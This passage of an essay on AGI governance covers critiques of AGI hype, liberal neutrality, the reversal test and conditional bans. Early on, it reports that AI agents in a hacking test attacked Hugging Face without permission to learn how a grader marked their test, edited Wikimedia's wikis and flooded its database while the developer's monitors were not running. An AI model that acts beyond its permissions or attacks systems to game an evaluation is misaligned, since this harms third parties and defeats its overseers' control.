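Against the third, Malone, a writer at the same university, says in a question-and-answer summary of the article that AI can't survive or act in the physical world on its own. A machine takeover would need general ability, motive and power together, so Mueller's argument succeeds if he is right that AI would lack any one of them. Mueller would replace general AI laws with specialised rules. Malone gives the examples of doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling copyright.

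The events of 2026 are a hard test for this argument. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, about 1,200 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the agents coordinated on a message board and sometimes duplicated one another's work or came into conflict. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, later found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis without permission and tried to exploit a public note-taking tool. They had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its database, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). In November, Common Dreams reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, while working with the company's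 Claude model.

Mueller's first point still holds as a point about definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that AGI is better understood as a contested research space than as a milestone the winning company can declare. But machines don't need humanlike general intelligence to be useful, or dangerous, in many fields at once. Companies now sell models that write software, prove theorems and find security holes, and lawmakers have to deal with that breadth whatever people call it.

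His second point is partly right. The July agents showed no sign of wanting to live or be free, and they broke in to learn about a check that graded their work. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* argues that the risk comes less from machines forming intentions than from people giving capable systems "increasingly consequential permissions". That explains much of what happened in July, since OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach but wasn't running them. Still, nobody gave the agents permission to attack Hugging Face. The worry about AGI also doesn't depend on machines having humanlike motives. Bostrom and others argue that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to seek information and access, because these help with almost any goal, and the July agents attacked Hugging Face just to find out how OpenAI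 marked a test.

The third point also holds up in part, since AI systems still run on computers that people own and can switch off. But a system can do a lot of harm without a body. In October, the security firm Wiz used AI tools to find critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of the web. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* reports that hacking attempts surged after the flaws became public, and that four European governments took several official websites offline. People directed the search, so it isn't evidence of machines out of control, but it shows how much damage purely digital abilities could do.

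Mueller's specialised rules would not have covered the July attack, which fell outside medicine, copyright or any other specialised field. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) traces such disagreements to different ideas of intelligence. People who see intelligence as one underlying capacity tend to favour rules on general capabilities, while those who see many kinds of intelligence prefer safety measures for particular settings, such as healthcare. Both kinds of rule are useful. A hospital needs its own standards for a diagnostic system, but somebody also has to supervise a company that is testing a general-purpose agent before the agent has any particular use.

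Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (August 2026) restated the case against organising policy around AGI. The essay describes a US government torn between fears that AI will escape control and that China will win a race to build it. On 2 June an executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The essay argues for treating AI as one more part of a global digital economy and letting markets constrain it. It is right that the policy was incoherent, but an incoherent response to a danger doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and the essay doesn't discuss the attack on Hugging Face.

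The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more defensible version of the capability claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it, but they expect AI to become far more advanced. Their main claim is that the economy may take decades to change even if AI methods improve quickly, because researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and organisations learn to use those products, each at its own pace.

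This claim still stands, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence about methods but little evidence about how soon hospitals will reorganise. The pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has since warned against dismissing companies' demonstrations of agents on long real-world tasks as puffery. Their view that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs looks less secure after July.

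### Who gains from talk of AGI

Even if AGI is possible, talk of it could distort policy. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". People who promise a machine that will solve every problem can justify almost any expense or harm involved in building it. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate, arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change because people aren't set up to coordinate on it. Governments that accept this reasoning may neglect work they already know how to do, such as helping people rebuild their homes after a flood.

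The AI Now Institute also thinks the promise of AGI protects the largest companies. Current methods depend on huge amounts of data and computing power, which a few companies control, and those companies need investors to keep paying for more. AGI is also easy to redefine. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count it as achieved once AI could generate $100 billion in profits, a target a company could move toward by raising prices without improving its AI.

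The institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the programme in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan, and it failed even by its own standards. This is a good reason to distrust official enthusiasm, but a weaker reason to expect the present effort to fail, because the programme's method, adding more computing power, has since worked far better.

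*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such a promise can last. Ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades if the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future, which makes the promise nearly impossible to check now. A clear test could have shown that insulin didn't work, because it had a single purpose. AGI has no agreed definition, use, date or business model, so its promoters can revise any of these and keep raising money. Investors hurry if AGI always seems close, and promoters can't be held to a date that stays vague. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion.

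The theory describes the incentives well, but Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and calls AGI a fiction that isn't technically feasible. That claim has become less plausible because AI has begun to make scientific discoveries, as its promoters said it would. Some of their predictions also have dates, so people can check them. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028. Hype and real progress can go together, as they did when Victorian investors lost fortunes on railways that still carry passengers.

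Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. They take long-term risks seriously but object to assuming that AGI is coming and then treating it as a fixed constraint on policy. They also object to attaching precise numbers to guesses, and to presenting the prevention of extinction as a neutral aim when the arithmetic behind it crowds out other moral concerns.

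A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the future could hold ten trillion people, and a research programme has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them from extinction. Its expected benefit is

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 10,000 lives.

The programme would then outrank a hospital that was certain to save 5,000 people, even if the one-in-a-billion figure was a guess. Loi and colleagues add that the method does not account for rights, which others' gains can't simply outweigh. They also suspect that it favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Human rights violations, for example, could weaken democracies until they could not cooperate against a catastrophe, but that chain is harder to model than a rogue machine.

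This is a fair objection to letting tiny probabilities settle policy, but it doesn't apply to everyone who worries about AGI. Bostrom's recent timing model includes only people now alive, and a parent who fears a one-in-ten chance of disaster within her children's lifetime can make her case without appealing to trillions of future people.

### Does AGI distract from present harms?

Critics often add that fear of AGI draws attention away from problems such as biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read either no headlines or five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then rated AI's possible effects. In two of the experiments, the catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that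 AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

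The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about two things at once, but weaker evidence about ministries, which have limited staff and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The experiments also tested frightening headlines, whereas much of the critics' complaint is about promises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at public and political debate and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to current harms has held steady and in some cases grown alongside talk of extinction. Loi and colleagues point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend. But the figure doesn't show that the money would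 otherwise have gone to investigating discrimination.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a more specific kind of distraction. If officials define AI safety as preventing future catastrophes, they will consult experts on catastrophe and leave out people who understand present harms. Developers can then talk about safety while resisting effective rules. This is a serious risk, but a government can avoid it by defining safety more broadly, without having to stop discussing AGI.

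The worry about power, unlike the worry about distraction, grows stronger as AI improves, and it would matter much less if AGI were only a marketing term. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and in April 2026 the company limited access to selected partners so they could repair their systems. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that the danger is real but still objects to the concentration of power. The Indian Express' *iMessage from Claude Mythos* argues against letting a private corporation decide who may use a tool that can expose weaknesses in systems the world depends on.

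### Supporting people instead of matching them

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues made an early case for a different research goal. They criticise what they call "actually existing AI", a programme that measures machines against people, favours machines that work without them, and puts money and decisions in the hands of a few engineers. They decline to "oppose" AGI because many of them find the term too poorly defined to be a meaningful target of opposition. They add that opposing AGI might also strengthen the idea that it is a sensible goal.

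Their economic argument distinguishes displacement, in which machines take over people's tasks, from reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks for people. In the United States, the two were roughly in balance from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Displacement then outpaced reinstatement. They cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the rise in wage inequality.

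They also argue that human-level performance is an especially poor target for researchers, because it is the stage at which workers lose the most and everyone else gains the least. Suppose a program translates half as well as a professional. Tourists use it to read menus, and translators keep their jobs. When it becomes almost as good, employers replace the translators, though the translations are no better and only somewhat cheaper. If it later becomes far better than any professional, further improvements benefit readers without displacing anyone else.

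Siddarth and colleagues prefer systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the results help medical researchers do work that the program can't. They also praise Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy, which help large numbers of people think and decide together.

Their argument depends on what people still do better than machines, so it weakens as AI improves. They accept that automating tasks at which machines "do and will exceed human capabilities" is not in itself a problem, which permits more automation as AI overtakes people at more tasks. The example of AlphaFold becomes less reassuring if another system can do the medical research too. A defender of augmentation would then need a different reason to keep people involved, such as the distribution of power or the value of work itself.

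*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) criticizes safety research for concentrating on bioterrorism, automated warfare and rogue machines, and calls for overhauling research and governance to protect "meaningful labor". Protecting such work doesn't depend on people doing it better than machines, but it does require a view about which work is meaningful.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), which continues the technical side of the programme, recommends groups of specialised systems that work together instead of ever larger general models. But it keeps AGI as a "useful reference point" for how broad their combined abilities should be, and predicts that the specialised systems will deliver many of the practical benefits people hope to get from AGI. Specialised systems that together did everybody's job would displace people as thoroughly as one general system.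 Specialisation may save energy or make systems easier to check, but it doesn't by itself keep people employed or in charge.

### Leaving the decision to the builders

Public projects can't easily stay independent while companies pursue AGI. Wikipedia is one of the successes that *How AI Fails Us* celebrates, yet Wikipedia's staff still had to deal with OpenAI's agents. People who want a public decision about AGI similarly reply to the critics that if governments ignore AGI, the companies trying to build it will decide for everyone.

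In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* contrasts this with President Trump's reply to a reporter's question about slowing down: "Whoever wins AI wins." A handful of executives were discussing how fast the world should approach superintelligence, and the government had declined to take part. Digital Watch, a policy newsletter, considers AGI predictions worth assessing even if some are hype, because of the "quiet danger of designing the future without meaningful public input". *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* calls for funding agencies to explain why general intelligence is valuable, which they can't do without mentioning it.

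The critics still want governments to regulate AI companies. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* proposes asking who controls the infrastructure, who approves a system's release, who checks its output and who answers for its failures. The resulting rules would apply whether or not a company calls its product AGI. For example, a rule that developers must isolate and monitor agents during dangerous tests would have applied to OpenAI in July, without a court having to decide whether the agents were generally intelligent. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects a treaty against superintelligence but calls for government standards and independent experts who can test and approve the more powerful systems.

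Loi and colleagues also reject the charge that they would leave AGI to the market. They complain that the belief that AGI is inevitable stops people from treating it as "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided like others". But if citizens treated AGI this way and decided to avoid it, governance would have taken a position on AGI.

The critics' answer works well for accidents and abuses, but less well for a company that follows every rule, reports every incident and then builds a superintelligence. Accountability determines who is responsible for the system, but not whether the company should have built it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that drastic measures could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. This is sensible as long as people can recover from mistakes, so the case for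 deciding earlier depends on how likely irreversible mistakes are.

### A humanist vision under another name

Some of the critics' alternatives are plainly humanist. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that "we can and should remain in control of", which combines a prediction with the central humanist demand that people stay in control. Loi and colleagues accuse others of an illusion of neutrality and openly base their own programme on justice, autonomy and human rights. They don't claim that machines must never surpass people, but they would hardly welcome a future in which machines made the important decisions.

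Siddarth and colleagues are harder to classify. They want technology to serve human flourishing, but they also look forward to humankind being "transformed by and with technology" in directions nobody can foresee, which a transhumanist could agree with. They are most committed to variety, so they would object to one small group choosing humanity's future, even if the group chose a humanist future.

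Mueller comes closest to neutrality. His claim that AGI is an illusion is about facts, and the Internet Governance Project would leave the direction of AI largely to markets. If someone built an AGI and proved it safe, he would lose his main argument against making policy about it, but that argument doesn't address whether AGI is desirable. Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor would want people to stay in control, and Siddarth and colleagues would ask who had chosen to build it and whose work it replaced.

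## Whether rules on AGI can be neutral

Liberal states can stay out of religious disputes partly because a Catholic and an atheist can be neighbors and each have most of what they want. Critics doubt that a state can stay out of the dispute over AGI in the same way. Their four main objections differ in how much they weaken the case for neutrality of aim, of justification and of effect.

### Nobody can opt out

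1. A state can be neutral about a way of life only if people who reject it can live without it, and people who want it can have it.
2. If AGI exists, it will change jobs, wars and politics even for people who never use it. If the state bans it, nobody can have it.
3. Therefore, a state can't be neutral about AGI.

Personal enhancement is different because each person can choose whether to use it. If a drug slowed ageing, someone could refuse it even if his neighbour took it. He might have to compete for jobs with people who had 60 years' experience, but he could still age naturally.

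Neutralists can reply that the first premise sets too high a standard. A country has one foreign policy, and pacifists live under the same army as everyone else. Neutralists ask only that officials justify such choices with reasons that don't depend on a contested view of the good life. They don't promise that every way of life will do equally well. *The Spirit of Anti-Neutralism* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians), written by a self-described liberal neutralist, endorses neutrality of aim and calls neutrality of effect "a bizarre ideal".

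The reply is sound, but it offers less than religious toleration did. People who lose the argument over AGI have no equivalent of a believer's freedom to attend his own church after losing the argument over an established one.

Rules may also become harder to justify neutrally as AI spreads. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) contrasts rules that regulate an activity from outside with systems that shape the relationships they govern. Before the internet, a state could set fair starting conditions for public debate and then not intervene. But whoever designs a system that ranks everyone's posts has to decide what people will see. If AGI systems came to allocate jobs, loans and medical care, somebody would have to make many more such decisions, and fewer of them would have an obviously neutral answer.

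### Doing nothing is also a choice

1. Companies are trying to build AGI and will continue unless somebody stops them.
2. A government that could stop them and doesn't is partly responsible for the result.
3. Therefore, a government that says nothing about AGI has sided with the people who want it.

In a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal ask whether the pursuit of AGI is "the kind of aim democracies should allow". They warn that the public may lose its chance to shape the project if it doesn't act now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a more general version of the argument. In this version, people in every society face options and pressures, and a state that could have changed these but chose not to "countenances" them.

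The best reply is Gaus's principle that coercion needs justification. Stopping a researcher takes force, so it needs more justification than leaving her alone. A state can permit astrology without endorsing it. Ronald Dworkin accepted that people can't escape one another's influence, but wanted their surroundings to be "created organically by the decisions of millions of people" instead of by political majorities.

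This argument is more convincing about astrology than about AGI, where a handful of companies make the important decisions and most of Dworkin's millions make none. Gaus's principle also helps a company less if its work might kill people, because the company must then justify that work to them. Few governments are silent, since they build computing centres, buy from AI companies and enforce those companies' patents.

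Waiting could also weaken the state's ability to decide later. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" between a state strong enough to crush liberty and one too weak to protect it, and argues that AGI could push a society out on either side. Better surveillance might make the government despotic, or private groups with AGI might make it irrelevant. A government can permit AGI without endorsing it, but it owes people a reason for the permission, and the prospect of deciding later may not be a good one.

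### What counts as harm

1. A neutral state may prevent harm but may not promote a vision of the good life.
2. People need a vision of the good life to decide what counts as harm.
3. Therefore, a state that prevents harm is already promoting a vision.

Many humanists would consider themselves harmed if machines surpassed people at everything worth doing, even if the machines hurt nobody. Transhumanists would count a 20-year delay in curing ageing as a harm, even if the delay was due to caution.

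The history of the harm principle gives the objection some support. Mill held that the state may coerce people only to stop them harming others, and he defended this partly by arguing that individuality is part of a good life. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz derived his version from the value of autonomy, and it also allows the state to stop people from harming themselves. Joel Feinberg instead treated autonomy as a right that holds even when overriding it would make someone's life better. His view therefore doesn't rely on a theory of the good life, but people disagree about such rights too.

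Neutralists can answer that disputes about some harms don't prevent agreement about others. Almost everyone counts death, injury and enslavement as harms. The disputed cases also look less disputed when we separate their parts. For example, "loss of human primacy" can mean loss of power or loss of status. Most transhumanists would have reason to object if people could no longer overrule machines, because people who hope to live very long lives won't want to live them under another's control. But only people with a particular idea of human dignity would call it a harm if machines merely wrote better symphonies.

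A government can delay AGI by declining to fund it or by forbidding companies to build it. Most people distinguish between harming someone and failing to help, so a government that declines to fund AGI has not harmed a dying man whom AGI would have cured. A government that forbids a company to build it is more like a policeman who holds a rescuer back from a burning house. The policeman may be right, because the house may be about to explode, but he still has to consider the man inside. A neutral state would have to count such deaths against a ban.

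It would then have to weigh them against the danger of going ahead. People who agree on a list of harms may still weigh them differently, and evidence about AI can't settle that disagreement. In Bostrom's timing model, for example, the best delay depends on how people value the later years of their lives.

### Choices nobody can take back

1. A neutral state leaves contested questions to its citizens, who can change their minds.
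2. Some outcomes of AGI would make it impossible to change course, such as human extinction or a dictatorship with an automated police force.
3. Therefore, leaving AGI to citizens' later choice may take the choice away from them.

Neutralists can accept this argument and use it as a reason to act. People need to be alive and free to pursue whatever they want from life, so a state can protect their ability to choose without telling them how to live.

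Delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during it. A woman who is 90 today can't use a cure that arrives in 2060. Extinction would be a far larger loss, since it would end everyone's choices, but the state would still have to decide how much risk of extinction justified how much delay. The principle of avoiding irreversible outcomes doesn't settle that question, because both options include one.

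### The reversal test

A preference for waiting may be prudent, or it may be status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. *The Reversal Test* proposes a way to tell the difference.

One of the studies they cite asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. The first group already had much more reliable service than the second. In the first group, 60.2% preferred the service they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own less reliable service, and 5.8% preferred the first group's.

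The reversal test applies to anything that comes in degrees. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even safely. If she also thinks it would be bad to lower it, she is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence, so she needs to explain why it is true. If she can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

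They put the same challenge to the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried that much longer lives might be worth less but did not wish for shorter ones. Some opponents of a change can meet the challenge. Someone who opposes making everyone four inches taller can answer that we would have to replace our clothes and doorways for no obvious benefit. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, may also meet it, because he seems to think that parents have too much control already.

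For AGI, we can apply the test to the abilities of the most capable AI systems. Some humanists would pass it, as Sandel does, because they would be glad if AI were less capable than it is now. Someone who welcomes today's diagnostic systems but wants nothing stronger has more to explain, because it would be odd if engineers had happened to reach the ideal level in December 2026. Someone who took the same position in 2023 would have set the limit at a very different level.

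Bostrom and Ord have a second test, the double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply damages people's brains, and everyone takes a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people are about to become cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so people who would let the poison disappear should also be willing to take the therapy without having been poisoned.

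The story works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. With AGI, the two meanings imply opposite policies. Keeping AI at its present level would require a ban, but without intervention, companies would keep improving it. A legislator who wants to leave things as they are therefore has to specify which meaning she intends.

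The tests are less useful for AGI than for safe enhancement. Suppose a defect in the world's computer chips had been holding AI back and was about to disappear, leaving systems that nobody could control. It would be sensible to preserve the defect. Bostrom and Ord stipulated that their therapy was safe, and they accept that risk can justify the status quo when the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They also say that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognised.

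Irreversibility causes another problem. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of making the world 10 points better and a 40% chance of making it 10 points worse.

- If people could undo a bad result at no cost, trying the technology would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.
- If they couldn't undo it, launching would be worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 points.
- If they could find out the result by doing research first, and the delay cost 1 point, waiting would be worth 6 − 1 = 5 points.

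When nobody can undo the launch of AGI, waiting is better than launching now, even though launching now is better than never launching. Someone may therefore oppose making AI either stronger or weaker today without believing that the present level is ideal. She may want to learn more before taking a step she can't reverse. The reversal test misses this because it only compares higher and lower levels of AI capability and leaves out the option of changing the level later.

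But this defends only a delay. If the harm from waiting exceeded 4 points, perhaps because many people were dying in the meantime, launching now would be better. Someone who opposed AGI permanently would still need a reason, though it might not be about consequences. Ober and Tasioulas, for example, claim that using an artificial mind as a tool would be slavery.

### Giving up on neutrality

Some people conclude that if the state can't avoid promoting some conception of the good, it might as well promote a true one. Bleeding Heart Libertarians argues that critics of neutrality often conflate these claims. No judge is perfectly impartial either, but that doesn't entitle judges to take sides. Perfectionists have better arguments than this for promoting a conception of the good.

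Raz argued that valuable ways of life often depend on political support, and that strict neutrality would threaten "many cherished aspects of our culture". If AI provided cheap music, lessons and companionship, for example, human musicians and teachers might largely disappear without anybody deciding they should. Raz believed there are many good but incompatible kinds of life, and that people need enough worthwhile options to be autonomous. A state that removed worthless options would therefore take away nothing of value.

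Neutralists think a government shows disrespect when it rules against people's considered views about how to live. Perfectionists reply that people can change their minds, so a government respects them by offering good reasons for its policies. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that views about how to live are so deeply bound up with people's search for meaning that if the state officially disparages them, it implies that the people who hold them are worth less.

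Steven Wall, another perfectionist, thinks a state that promotes the good should support ideals even-handedly when several have followers in the society and reason can't rank them. *Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* (2024) makes a perfectionist case for neutrality in particular areas of life, such as religion, language and speech. According to the paper, the details rest on controversial judgements about what is good for people.

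If reason can't rank humanism and transhumanism, a perfectionist government following Wall's principle would treat them much as a neutral government would. Perfectionism alone doesn't tell us which ranks higher, even if reason can rank them. A follower of Raz might oppose AGI because it would leave people with too few worthwhile things to do, or support it because it would give them centuries to do such things.

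Perfectionists often prefer gentle methods, such as subsidising art. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* defends a moderate perfectionism that uses such methods, and argues that the indirect coercion involved is justifiable. But a subsidy for AGI is less gentle than a subsidy for opera, because people who dislike opera can stay at home, while nobody can opt out of AGI. This problem is as serious for perfectionists as for neutralists. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* warns that using state coercion to favour one side in an apparently unresolvable dispute is likely to lead to conflict and oppression. The warning applies especially when the losing side can't avoid the result.

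### Does policy need a picture of the good future?

There is also a more practical case for having a vision. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, used the term "AI ideal governance" for the study of what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He argued that describing such a future would help people steer towards it, and that rivals would find it easier to cooperate if they shared an attractive goal. He also suggested making some promises early. Countries may agree to share the wealth from AI while they don't yet know which of them will grow rich from it, but the eventual winner might be less generous.

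*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025) similarly criticizes AI governance as too "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending". It calls for governance to express a positive vision of human flourishing, which it argues requires political stability and economic empowerment. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that governments can't just deal with the most urgent problem and then the next, because many problems will arrive at once and their remedies may conflict. For example, faster AI development might cure diseases sooner, while slower development would leave more time to improve security. A government can't easily choose between them without some idea of the future it is aiming for.

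Some worry that an official picture of the future would leave no room for people who want something else. To make this point, Robert Nozick listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Karl Popper thought utopian politics leads to violence.

AGI makes this worry more serious, because it could help a government enforce its picture for a very long time. Dafoe lists "robust totalitarianism" among the main dangers of advanced AI, since lie detectors and autonomous weapons could make a regime almost impossible to resist. But he says that preventing dangerous AI may require centralised control or extensive surveillance. He regards security and autonomy as the two crucial principles for AI governance and acknowledges that they are in tension.

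Defenders of ideal governance can reply that an ideal may describe institutions instead of private lives, and that people can revise it. Nozick himself imagined a framework in which people could form many kinds of communities and leave them when they liked. His framework shows that an ideal can allow pluralism, but it gives little guidance about AGI, because all the communities share a world in which AGI either exists or doesn't. A community can ban AGI within its own borders, but the ban doesn't stop others from building it.

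### Reasons everyone can accept

Imperfect neutrality may still be better than none. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), which is about AI systems rather than the rules governing them, finds that systems can't achieve neutrality by acting or by declining to act, but that approximating it can be valuable.

A government could approximate neutrality by justifying its laws only with public reasons, meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept. This presupposes a standard for who counts as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three:

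- On the strictest, people must hold views that would survive new information and critical reflection.
- On the middle standard, their views must be consistent and fit the evidence they have.
- On the most lenient, their views need only come from an effort to find meaning in life.

Officials who used the strictest standard of reasonableness could dismiss many religious objections to AGI, and perhaps many hopes of uploading too. The most lenient standard would count as reasonable both people who think God forbids artificial minds and people who think God is waiting for them, so officials would have to rely on reasons both groups could accept.

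Public reason also presupposes that the shared reasons are enough to decide the matter. They are enough to justify testing AI for dangerous abilities, but they don't settle whether a century of extra life is worth a 5% risk of killing everyone, because reasonable people give different answers. Which reasons are shared also depends on who has to accept them. If officials must also consider people not yet born, they have to be more careful about extinction and give less weight to a delay of a few decades.

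### Keeping options open

MacAskill agrees that utopias have a bad record, since each generation's perfect society tends to look dreadful to later ones. He therefore proposes "viatopia", a stage from which society could still reach many good futures. He compares this to a teenager getting a good education before she knows what to do with her life, and to lost hikers climbing to higher ground to look around. Rawls listed "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever their other goals. MacAskill suggests that societies have equivalents, including material abundance, technological capability, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe.

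Forethought's *Better Futures* lists ways to keep options open, including preventing autocracy after AGI, slowing the rapid growth of AI capabilities and making explicitly temporary commitments. For example, a treaty that expires after 20 years lets people reconsider a decision without having to overturn it first.

This approach is less neutral than it sounds. Catastrophe is bad for nearly everyone, but abundance and technological capability appeal more to a transhumanist than to someone who thinks people flourish partly through their limits. MacAskill also wants society to be on course for a "near-best" future, which is far more ambitious than leaving people alone.

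Keeping one option open can also close another. Building a superintelligence would rule out a future in which nobody had built one, while waiting would keep both futures possible, so in the short run keeping options open favours the humanist. But waiting closes options for people who will die soon, so advocates of keeping options open have to decide whose options count and how much. They can't just count possible futures, because a thousand that differ only in trivial details are not worth more than two that differ in whether people are free.

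MacAskill has compared viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, according to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. The idea is to lock in a process for making decisions instead of a particular result. But the Convention's process gave enslaved people no vote while counting three-fifths of them towards their states' seats in Congress, and Americans ended slavery only after a civil war. Choosing a process for AGI likewise means deciding whether future generations or AI systems should have a say. It also means assuming that careful public reasoning is a good way to decide, which is plausible but not neutral, because someone who thinks scripture has already answered the question has no reason to keep it open.

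### A ban with conditions

A conditional prohibition looks like a compromise, since both humanists and transhumanists can support one. The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence both call for a ban that would lift once there was public support and scientific consensus on safety.

However, a conditional ban assumes that the answer should be no until somebody proves otherwise. A law could instead allow development until scientists agreed that it was dangerous and the public wanted it to stop. If scientists and the public never reached agreement, the choice between these laws would decide whether development stayed banned, as humanists want, or continued, as their opponents want.

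The difference could last a long time. If the conditions had a 5% chance of being met each year, a ban would last 20 years on average. At 1%, the average would be a century, and most people now alive would experience the ban as permanent.

Humanists argue that a ban on AGI is easier to reverse than a launch, which is a neutral reason to start with a ban. This argument is strongest if the ban really is easy to lift, so a conditional ban should have a review date and clear criteria for the evidence needed to lift it. Otherwise, the ban could become permanent without humanists ever having to defend their vision.

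The conditions are also open to interpretation. "Safely" depends on what counts as a harm, and "controllably" rules out Sparrow's kind master. That seems right if we value freedom from domination, but it would disappoint a transhumanist who was willing to trade that freedom for a cure. Public buy-in is different because the law could let voters act on their own reasons without endorsing any of them. Citizens can refuse their consent because they fear extinction, value human limits or dislike technology companies.

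### What is left of neutrality

Rules on AGI cannot be neutral in effect, because some people's deepest hopes will fail whether or not AGI is built, and those people won't be able to live apart from the result. Rules can be neutral in aim, meaning that the government doesn't set out to promote any particular vision of the future, but this standard is too easy to meet. A government could meet it while a few companies decide for everyone whether AGI is built.

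Neutrality of justification is the sense of neutrality worth keeping, though only in part. While AGI remains dangerous, officials can defend safety tests, limits on private power and even a temporary ban by citing the risk of death, domination and the loss of future choices, which humanists and transhumanists both have reason to care about. But officials will still have to decide how much risk justifies how much delay, and there is no neutral formula for deciding that.

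If engineers learned to build an AGI that people could control, neutralists would allow it by default. Humanists could fairly reply that allowing it would also be a decision about whether to build AGI.

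## How laws have judged whether a technology is wanted

Legislators have asked whether several technologies are worth having, as well as whether they are safe. Their decisions about radiation, genetically modified organisms and human cloning suggest how officials might handle the same question about AGI. Most AI laws do not address that question, although many open with a statement about humanity.

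### Radiation has to be worth the dose

Radiation protection starts with a principle called justification, which forbids any new use of radiation unless it will do more good than harm. If a use passes this test, regulators then require doses to be kept as low as reasonably achievable and limit how much any one person may receive.

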